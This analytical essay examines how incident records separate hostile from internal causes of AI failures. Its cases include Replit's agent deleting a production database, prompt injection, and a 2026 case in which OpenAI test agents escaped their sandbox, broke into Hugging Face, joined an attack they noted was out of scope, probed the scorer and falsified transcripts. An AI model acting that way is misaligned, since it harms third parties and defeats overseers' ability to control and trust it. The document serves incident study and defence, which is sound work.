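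Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, during a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live ("production") database of a customer, Jason Lemkin. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and called this "unacceptable". According to Fortune (2025), Replit then began to separate test and production databases automatically.

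The best evidence of an internal cause is Masad's admission that his own product was at fault. A company whose product has destroyed a customer's data has good reason to mention any sign of an intruder. But he wrote the post within days of the deletion, and NDTV reports that he was still promising a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. When Lemkin questioned it, it said, among other things, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A language model generates such an answer from the conversation so far, including the user's complaints, and the answer may not match what led to the command. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then restored it.

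The other event involved Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token for the project had overly broad permissions. An outsider used it to add malicious code to the assistant's public repository, and an automatic process included the code in version 1.84.0. Customers received the code, but a syntax error stopped it from running, so nobody lost anything.

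AWS could identify the cause from the malicious code, its route into the repository and the token that had allowed it. BeyondMachines reports that the outsider also came forward, contacting the news site 404 Media to expose what he called Amazon's "AI security theater". Even if he wanted only publicity, he meant to subvert the system, so the cause was hostile.

AWS was less definite at first, reporting only that someone had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification", according to thenote.app's copy of the original notice, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Two days later, AWS referred in the notice to a "threat actor" and confirmed that the code had reached customers. The public vulnerability record, reproduced in stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0*, lists the weakness type as "Embedded Malicious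 Code". That category describes the hostile act but omits the badly configured token, an internal fault that the outsider needed.

If the malicious code had worked, Amazon's customers might have seen a coding assistant destroy their data, much as Lemkin did. To determine whether an attacker was responsible, they would have needed the history of the software and of everything the assistant had read, because the command alone would not have shown this.

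### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

An attacker can make an assistant fail without changing its software. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a document, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and words a request so that it defeats the model's safeguards.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks both expose a fault in the system itself. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and prompt injection succeeds when the model treats part of that material as an instruction. A jailbreak succeeds when safeguards that block a plainly worded request fail to block the same request in another form. In both cases the weakness existed before the attack, so any resulting loss has both an adversarial and an internal cause.

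An attack may exploit more than one weakness, and the second is often easier for an engineer to repair. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes prompt injection problems that security researchers found in two of the company's coding tools. An attack required the user to open a malicious file during a chat session. The tools could also run certain commands without asking the user to confirm them, and a confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop the attack.

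The same weaknesses can cause a loss without an attacker. Suppose a project's installation notes include a step for developers to delete the old database before installing. A user asks an agent to summarise the notes, and the agent deletes the database. The notes caused the loss, but their author meant no harm. OLMo 2's safeguards sometimes failed when a request merely included a word limit, so a safeguard's failure doesn't prove that the user tried to defeat it.

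An investigator has to show both that the text caused the failure and that someone wrote it to do harm. The text itself may help establish intent. AWS mentions invisible characters that could disguise commands, and these are much harder to explain innocently than a visible instruction.

### Running the task again without the suspect text

An engineer can often repeat an agent's task with one thing changed, much as a developer can repeat a stage of training. She restores the agent to its state before it read the suspect text, then runs the task both with the text and without it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so she has to repeat both versions many times. Let p₁ be the share of runs that fail with the text and p₀ the share that fail without it. The probability of causation, the probability that the original failure would not have happened without the text, is:

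(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the agent deletes a database in 30 per cent of runs with a suspect web page and 3 per cent of runs without it. In 100 runs with the page, about three of the 30 failures would have happened anyway, so the page caused the other 27, or 90 per cent of the failures.

This calculation assumes no confounding, meaning that apart from the page, the two sets of runs don't differ in anything that affects failure. A replay can meet this condition because the engineer decides which runs include the page. Logs from ordinary use often can't, since users who opened the page may also have given the agent harder tasks.

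The formula also assumes that the page never prevents a failure. If the page sometimes distracts the agent from making a mistake, fewer than three of the 30 failures would have happened without it. The probability of causation then lies between 90 and 100 per cent, and the formula gives the lower limit.

The estimate of 90 per cent also becomes more precise with more runs. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone leaves a range of about 68 to 97 per cent. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to about 86 to 93 per cent.

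The probability of causation for the same page would be lower with a less reliable agent. If the agent deletes the database in 20 per cent of runs without the page and in 30 per cent with it, the probability is only 33 per cent.

The engineer can test an internal fault in the same way. Suppose she keeps the hostile page but makes the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, and the failure rate falls from 30 to 1 per cent. The probability of causation for the missing confirmation step is then 97 per cent. The probability for the page is still 90 per cent, so the two figures add up to more than 100 per cent and can't be shares of the blame.

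These figures don't show whether the page was hostile. The investigator might use Bayes's rule and evidence about the page's author to estimate a 70 per cent probability of malice. If that estimate doesn't depend on the replay, the probability that a hostile page caused the loss is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. If someone has poisoned the training data, the replay may wrongly suggest that there was no attack, by identifying only the harmless phrase that triggers the planted behaviour.

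The engineer also has to decide what to put in place of the suspect text. Deleting a long passage shortens the model's input, which may change its behaviour regardless of what the passage said. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists neutral text of the same length among the possible substitutes. Another option is to keep the words but change their apparent source. In one experiment the paper cites, the rates at which models openly corrected a false claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on whether the claim appeared as their own reasoning or came from a user, a tool or memory.

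### What breaks a replay

The provider may have replaced the model since the failure, so the engineer may be testing a different system. Customers who use a model on a provider's servers often have no copy of the old version. Even if the old version is still available, Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that models hosted by a provider may not allow an exact replay.

Live tools also make it hard to rerun the agent under the same conditions. The attacker may have taken down the web page, and the agent may have deleted a database that the rerun needs. An engineer can play back the tools' recorded responses, but only until the agent makes a request it did not make the first time. She also has to start from a point before any damage was done. If she removes the hostile text from the agent's history but doesn't restore the files it deleted, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen without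 the attack.

A saved state can also be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed series of actions instead of a language model, so any differences had to come from the environment. The five copies restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

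The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every difference disappeared. An engineer who compared the copies only with one another would have thought the replay was faithful.

The final outcome was the same in all of their tests, so an omission of this kind won't always mislead an investigator. She also doesn't need identical runs to estimate p₁ and p₀, only failure rates that match the original system's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how closely a restored run with an unedited history matches the live one, but they found no such measurement in any of the replay methods they reviewed. Some methods do include a related check. For example, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, which compares each changed action with a repeat of the original action as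 a placebo.

Many logs record what agents produced but not everything they read. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that in the TraceElephant benchmark, complete records improved the attribution of failures by up to 76.5 per cent. Missing inputs are an especially serious problem when the investigator suspects prompt injection, because a log of outputs would show the agent's strange behaviour but not the hostile text that prompted it.

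Finally, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose it does so in half of all runs and never fails in those. The measured failure rates with and without the hostile text fall from 30 and 3 per cent to 15 and 1.5 per cent, and the probability of causation stays at 90 per cent. But the hostile text may itself make a run look like a test. If the model detects the test in half of the runs with the text and in none without it, the rates are 15 and 3 per cent. The probability of causation then falls to 80 per cent, so the replay understates the effect of the attack.

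### Finding the responsible agent and step

Many AI systems divide a task among several agents. One may search the web, another write code and a third check the result. An investigator has to know where in the log to look before she can replay a failure with one thing changed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition combines the counterfactual test with the rule of blaming the first cause. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial answers.

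Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same work. The best method for finding the responsible agent gave the model the whole log at once and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. The best method for finding the decisive step gave the model one step at a time and was right 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11.6 per cent for random guessing.

Newer methods do better on the part of Who&When with automatically generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps. The best original method found the decisive step there in about 26 per cent of cases when it knew the correct answer to the task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a method that found it in 36.2 per cent. In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported finding the step in 55.2 per cent of cases and the agent in 71.2 per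 cent, using a graph of how the steps influenced one another. The newer figures don't cover the hand-built systems, whose logs run to as many as 130 steps. All three original methods scored close to zero on the longest of those logs.

Methods that are unreliable for a single failure can still help decide what to repair. In the hand-built system, all three original methods were often wrong about individual cases but correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often.

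Most of these methods use only the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that someone reading a log can't tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead reruns the system from a chosen step and measures how much the outcomes change, using Shapley values when several steps interact. So far it has been validated only on invented systems with known causes of failure.

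Another remedy is to create failures with known causes. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures. But inserted errors can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the eight text-based systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, so a program could find the error just by checking where the reasoning stops.

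### Do the benchmarks include attacks?

Who&When labels which agent failed and when, but has no label for a hostile cause. Who&When Pro has 18 kinds of error, in families such as reasoning, planning and coordination, but no family covers attacks. A program could therefore score perfectly on either benchmark without having to recognise an attacker.

Some safety benchmarks do include hostile causes. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, collected 1,000 agent runs, 497 of them unsafe, and gave each unsafe run one of eight sources of risk:

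| Kind of cause | Sources in ATBench |
|---|---|
| Hostile | Malicious user instruction or jailbreak; direct prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; tampered tool description; manipulated tool output |
| Hostile or not | Malicious or vulnerable tool; unreliable information |
| Internal | The agent's own failure |

Annotators label the earliest factor that made the run unsafe and how the agent then misbehaved, for example by acting without confirmation. As with NERC's two codes for power lines, the second label can record an internal weakness that the first leaves out.

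OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly sorted 73.7 per cent of the runs into safe and unsafe, but named the right source in only 33.6 per cent of the unsafe ones. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 46.8 per cent. The scores for naming the source probably understate how well the models separate attacks from internal errors, because a model that confuses two kinds of prompt injection has still recognised an attack. Newer models may do better.

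The results varied greatly with the type of attack. GPT-5.4 identified 73.8 per cent of the malicious user instructions and jailbreaks but almost none of the malicious tools. In one example, an attacker had tampered with a tool's description, but most of the models attributed the problem to unreliable information or the user. A loss record based on such judgments would undercount attacks made through tools.

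ATBench is also an imperfect substitute for real incidents. A language model generated all the runs, and human reviewers corrected detailed labels in 129 of the 497 unsafe ones. *HINTBench* (2026) includes both safe and unsafe runs but none with an attacker, so it can't test whether an investigator would tell an attack from an internal error.

Readers can also mistake a benchmark's mix of attacks for a finding about which attacks are most dangerous. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, and found that responses from online services carried the hostile content in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks they could classify. Such responses were common among the successes because the benchmark's designers had put the hostile content in them in 84.6 per cent of the tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a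 range of 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference in risk.

### Ruling out the test and the environment

Jarmak advises engineers to rule out faults in the evaluator and the environment before blaming an agent. A broken dependency, a wrong permission or an unreliable test can make a correct action look like a mistake. Engineers can run the same task with a different agent, test program or environment to see whether the failure comes from the task or from the part they replaced.

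Failures can also arise between the model and its tools. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compares ways to detect when intervening software altered a command before it reached the tool. A language model that read the logs attributed 97 of 102 failures to the agent's model, but human reviewers had traced 56 of the 102 to the intervening software, so the language model was wrong about at least 51 of those 56. Merely faulty software would still be an internal cause, but if an attacker had altered the software, the same mistake would record an attack as an internal failure.

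Jarmak's guide lists 13 places where a failure may enter a system, such as planning, retrieval, verification and recovery. The list has no entry for deliberate attacks. An engineer using it would need a separate field to record whether anyone meant harm, since an attack could enter at several of these points.

Because automated attribution is so often wrong, Jarmak lets programs rank suspicious steps and retrieve similar cases but requires a named person to approve any attribution that changes a repair, a test result or who is held responsible. A finding that an attack caused the failure needs that approval. The reviewer should record the evidence, the alternatives she considered and how confident she is.

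She may also leave the cause unresolved, provided she records which missing observation would have settled it. If an agent deletes a database after reading a web page that nobody saved, she should mark the entry "masked" and note that the page is missing. If someone later finds a copy, an engineer can run the test that required it.

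## How AI incident records handle the split, and what happens when the AI is the attacker

Other organisations can learn from a finding about an agent's failure only if someone records it where they can read it. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects alleged harms and near misses involving AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts its size in March 2026 at 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found that AI developers and the organisations using their systems seldom report incidents themselves. The person who classifies an incident therefore usually knows much less about it than the owner of a failed power line knows about an outage.

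### Whose intent the codes describe

The AI Incident Database offers several sets of cause codes. An early set, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has a field for the "probable level of intent". The database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and four incidents that were "deliberate or expected". That last code applies if the system acted more or less as at least one of the people responsible for it expected. The field therefore can't be used to count attacks. If outsiders trick a chatbot into posting insults, for example, its owner did not expect the result, so a coder who follows the definitions should record an accident.

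A newer classification from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has fields for entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as "other".

"Intentional" here means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal, which need not be malicious. The same page lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and 76 under privacy and security. Even if all of those were intentional, another 57 intentional incidents would fall in other categories, such as discrimination.

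Most of the 283 malicious incidents were not attacks on an AI system either, since 193 of them involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A deepfake generator that makes a convincing video for a scammer, for example, has worked as designed. Attacks on AI systems are a subcategory of privacy and security, so the coder can have classed at most 76 of the 988 incidents (8 per cent) as such attacks.

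By November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository reported that about half of all incidents were intentional, and its incident timeline shows that share rising. Fraud's share also rose, and image, voice and video generators now account for around half of reported incidents. The trend is poor evidence that attacks on AI are increasing, because people may instead be misusing working systems more often.

The coder of the newer set chose "other" for only 1 per cent of incidents, whereas 24 per cent of those in the CSET set were "unclear". The sets cover different incidents, but the gap is large, and the newer set was coded by a language model. Mylius's tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), sends the reports on each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which summarises them, picks the codes and writes a short justification. Human researchers gave up more often when they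 applied the same fields to published descriptions of risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reports that they found too little information in 136 of 1,725 descriptions, or 8 per cent.

### Causes inferred from outside

A third set of codes covers technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, start from the fact that outsiders seldom know why an AI system failed. In their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, an expert first records the system's goal, which news reports nearly always reveal. The expert then draws on earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, and on their own knowledge, to infer how this system probably worked and what probably went wrong.

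The expert labels each code "known" if she is nearly certain of it and "potential" if she thinks it likely, and attaches the supporting passage from the news report. In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were "potential", and each incident had 3.8 technical causes on average. The labels let a reader discard the guesses, as did the Navy's old codes for missing aircraft. But an expert who consults earlier incidents can repeat the earlier coders' mistakes. If they rarely considered an attack, she has less reason to consider one.

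The most common known cause on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, followed by "unsafe exposure or access", with 47. The second label could mean that someone left a system exposed or that an intruder got in, and GMF has no separate field for whether anyone meant harm.

### How often coders agree

If two people code the same incidents, some of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

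κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each call half of 100 incidents intentional. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 78, kappa is (0.78 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a test in which human coders decided whether incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles. The humans' agreement with each other scored 0.56, and a language model's agreement with them scored 0.69, but the test had too few pairs of coders to show that the model was as good as a person. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, two people independently coded 150 of the incidents. Their agreement was acceptable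 on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed.

Neither test measured agreement on intent. The MIT AI Risk Repository says its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting article. Even a fairly accurate coder can distort the count of rare causes. If 4 per cent of incidents are attacks, and the coder misclassifies one in ten attacks and one in ten other incidents, the record will show about 13 per cent as attacks.

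### Duties to report

Governments have begun to seek reports from people closer to the incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common form for reporting AI incidents in 2025. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, cut 88 possible criteria to 29, made seven of them mandatory, and wanted anyone to be able to report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain that people reporting an incident can mark the AI system as a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose among causes such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse.

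Misuse still differs from an attack on the system. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI site, objects that the form lacks the details security staff need. They must decide whether to publicise a weakness, and that decision depends on how many attackers already know about it. The article suggests either adding fields for security incidents or flagging them for a separate process, and allowing an incident to be transferred if an apparent accident turns out to reveal an exploitable weakness. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) adds that many weaknesses of AI models are well known, but nobody knows whether attackers use them in practice. Recording the exact exploit would help to find out.

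The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Under Article 73, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies give the likely cause on the European Commission's template and leave the definitive cause to the final report. The Act's definition doesn't depend on malice, whereas the NIS2 directive requires any suspicion of malice to be reported within a day.

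California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, builds some causes into its definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers four kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model using deception to escape its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The first will usually involve an intruder, and the last two concern the model's own behaviour. The developer must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

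| Record | Question about malice | Who answers | If the cause is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | None, only whether the outcome was expected | Annotators | "Unclear" |
| GMF | None | Outside experts | Cause marked "potential" |
| MIT fields | None, since intent includes harmless goals | Language model | "Other" |
| OECD form | "Intentional misuse" is one option | Anyone | Most criteria are optional |
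| EU AI Act | None in the definition | Provider of the system | Root cause can wait for the final report |
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access is one of four triggers | Developer | No provision in the definition |

### Blaming outsiders

Developers know the most about a failure, but they also have the most to gain from attributing it to an attack, which suggests a clever enemy rather than careless engineering.

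In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a "coordinated attack" by some users. He also admitted that the attack had exploited a vulnerability, called this a critical oversight and accepted full responsibility. His account describes a mixed loss, with both a hostile and an internal cause. A record that listed only the hostile cause would miss that anyone releasing a chatbot on Twitter should expect such users.

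In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's instructions, which it said had bypassed the normal review. The company described a breach of its internal policies and promised checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which suggests that an insider, not an outside attacker, made the change. The act was deliberate, but xAI did not publicly explain the person's motive, so a record-keeper could not code it as hostile.

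Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. A few days after that, xAI apologised and instead emphasised an update that had been active for 16 hours and had made the bot echo users' extremist posts. The update was an internal cause, but xAI stressed that it was independent of the underlying language model. A company can also protect its main product from blame by defining the system so narrowly that the cause falls outside it.

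A company that sells security may prefer admitting a bug to admitting an intrusion, so the incentive is not always to blame outsiders. Each of these accounts also contained an admission the company would rather not have made, and such admissions are usually more reliable than the parts that shift blame. A record should name who supplied the explanation, so that readers can consider that source's interests.

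### One intrusion, two records

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own AI agents were responsible.

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. They escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report calls these actions "unintended" and a by-product of the agents' attempts to pass the test. The event is an attack in Hugging Face's record and an internal failure in OpenAI's.

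The two companies discovered the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents kept their files. If the companies had not compared evidence, a statistician combining their records would have counted two losses, one hostile and one internal, so records of such events need a shared reference number.

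OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks in the test, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Human decisions also contributed. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same test and decided they did not need to stop it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend) as of security. The breach also depended on Hugging Face's own weaknesses, so for Hugging Face it was a mixed loss.

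METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a second account. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

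OpenAI says the agents looked for solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had written that the scorer would check how they obtained an answer, but it apparently did not. In both accounts, the agents aimed to pass the test, and neither account mentions a human attacker. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Where the two accounts differ matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were studying the scorer.

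Agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale, so the investigators, like Stuxnet's victims, were working partly from false records. METR's team also had only six days on OpenAI's premises, relied on AI tools that it calls often unreliable, and did not check OpenAI's report. Its findings on the agents' behaviour are independent, but the wider claim that nobody directed the agents rests more on OpenAI's investigation, which outside advisers helped to validate.

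These findings still do not fully identify the root cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Removing parts of that data and retraining would be better still, since this would test causes that cannot be tested by rerunning the finished model.

It is unclear whether SB 53 would have required a report. Nobody was hurt, which rules out two of the four definitions. The definition covering deception might apply, because agents tried to disguise how they had obtained their answers, but only if the disguise materially increased catastrophic risk.

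### A test with the wrong settings

A wrongly configured test would be a third possible cause, alongside the attack that the victim sees and the model's behaviour. Suppose that a tester means to give an agent the address of a practice server but enters a real company's address by mistake, and the agent attacks it as instructed. With the right address, the agent would have attacked the practice server in the same way and harmed nobody, so the probability of causation for the wrong address is close to 100 per cent, and retraining the model would be the wrong repair. If the agent instead finds signs that the server is real and carries on, the case becomes more like OpenAI's, and the record should include both the wrong address and the model's behaviour as causes.

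### Three ways to code the loss

One option is to classify incidents from the victim's perspective and code every intrusion as hostile. Victims can do this on the first day, and they need much the same defences whoever is breaking in. But this coding would distort the base rate that later investigators need. If half the intrusions in a record came from escaped AI tests, the record would overstate how often criminals attack, and police would look for criminals in cases that involved none.

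A second option is to classify incidents by human intent. Nobody at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face, so the loss is internal for OpenAI and an outside accident, like a storm, for Hugging Face. This fits the usual meaning of malice and avoids having to decide whether a program can intend anything. But it puts 700 agents that coordinated an intrusion in the same group as a digger that cuts a cable, even though the agents looked for another way in when the first was blocked. The victim also often cannot apply the rule, because Hugging Face had no way to know on 16 July whether a person was behind the attack.

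The remaining option is a separate category for harmful actions by someone's own system, much as the US military classifies friendly fire separately from enemy action.

| Event | Victim's view | Human intent | Separate category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hostile | Not hostile | Own system's action |
| OpenAI's agents disable one of its own servers | Hostile | Internal | Own system's action |
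| A mistyped address sends an agent against a real company | Hostile | Not hostile | Own system's action |
| A criminal orders an agent to attack a company | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile |

The case in the second row also happened. In early July, the agents' activity put OpenAI's internal package server out of service, so OpenAI was both the victim and the developer. The separate category groups this outage with the intrusion that followed, which is useful to anyone trying to prevent another such incident.

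The comparison with friendly fire is imperfect because Hugging Face and OpenAI were not on the same side in any operation. A missile that strays into a neutral country is a closer comparison. The category also gives developers a new outsider to blame, since a company that once blamed hackers could blame a rogue model and leave out the staff who ignored the alerts or set up the test wrongly. In the third row, the code alone would not show the most important cause.

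The category works better as two fields, one for what acted (a person, an AI system or neither) and one for whether any person meant harm. Hugging Face could have entered "unknown" in both on 16 July and completed them after OpenAI's call. The MIT fields are close to this, but their definition of intent is ambiguous in this case. The intrusion was an expected result of pursuing the agents' goal but an unexpected result of pursuing OpenAI's, so a coder could defend either answer.

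### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a division that handles some of these cases, based partly on who has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the AI to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise from the interaction of many people and systems, with no single one at fault.

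The criminal's agent is then a case of misuse, and the mistyped address is a mistake by the agent's tester. OpenAI's agents look misaligned, since they noted that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. The repairs would differ, with stricter controls on users for misuse, better testing procedures for mistakes, and changes to training for misalignment.

The main objection to the division is that it depends on what the model knew. Investigators can read the model's written reasoning, but that may not match what produced the action, and some of OpenAI's agents were tampering with their transcripts. Hugging Face could not have applied the division without OpenAI's records. Prompt injection is also hard to classify, because the attacker is neither the user nor the AI. Part of the cause may also be structural, since 1,200 agents were influencing one another.

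Shah and colleagues would accept some of this, because they wrote the division to organise research on safeguards and say that its areas overlap and do not cover everything. In a loss record, the labels would work best as an extra field that the developer fills in after an investigation, with "unknown" as an option.

### Counting failures of a model with many copies

Calculating a rate from any of these codes requires a unit of exposure, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million single questions and fails seriously 20 times. An agent built on the same model completes 100,000 tasks of 200 actions each and also fails seriously 20 times. The agent has 200 failures per million tasks, while the chatbot has two per million questions. Measured per action, the agent has only one failure per million and looks twice as safe as the chatbot. A customer deciding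 whether to give the agent a whole task needs the per-task rate.

For losses caused by attacks, exposure should include only sessions an attacker could reach, such as those in which the model read web pages or email from strangers. Public databases have no exposure figures for either attacks or internal failures, so a rise in incidents may only mean that more people use AI.

Incident records should also give separate rates for testing and ordinary use, because a pooled rate would describe neither. After the intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

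Copies of one model raise a further difficulty. Two aircraft of the same type wear separately, so one may have a cracked part while the other is sound. All copies of a model have the same weights, and an input that defeats one is likely to defeat the others. Let p be the probability that the model fails on a given input, which varies from input to input. If two copies receive the same input and choose their words independently, then:

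P(both fail) = average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

Suppose the model fails half the time on 2 per cent of inputs and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 1 per cent. Two unrelated systems with that rate would both fail on one input in 10,000, but two copies of this model both fail on one in 200, which is 50 times as often. If a company uses one copy to back up the other, the backup will fail in half the cases where it is needed. An attacker who finds one of these inputs can send it to every copy on the same day.

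OpenAI's agents were even less independent because they communicated. One agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on the message board for others to use, and METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone. The formula leaves out this kind of dependence, so it would understate the chance of many copies failing at once.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model across many deployments is one incident or several. For the attack on Hugging Face, an analyst could count either a single event or 700 failures among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. If the 700 failures were independent, the failure rate would be uncertain by about 7 per cent either way from chance alone. If they were one event, the expected number of such events in a test of that size could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6.
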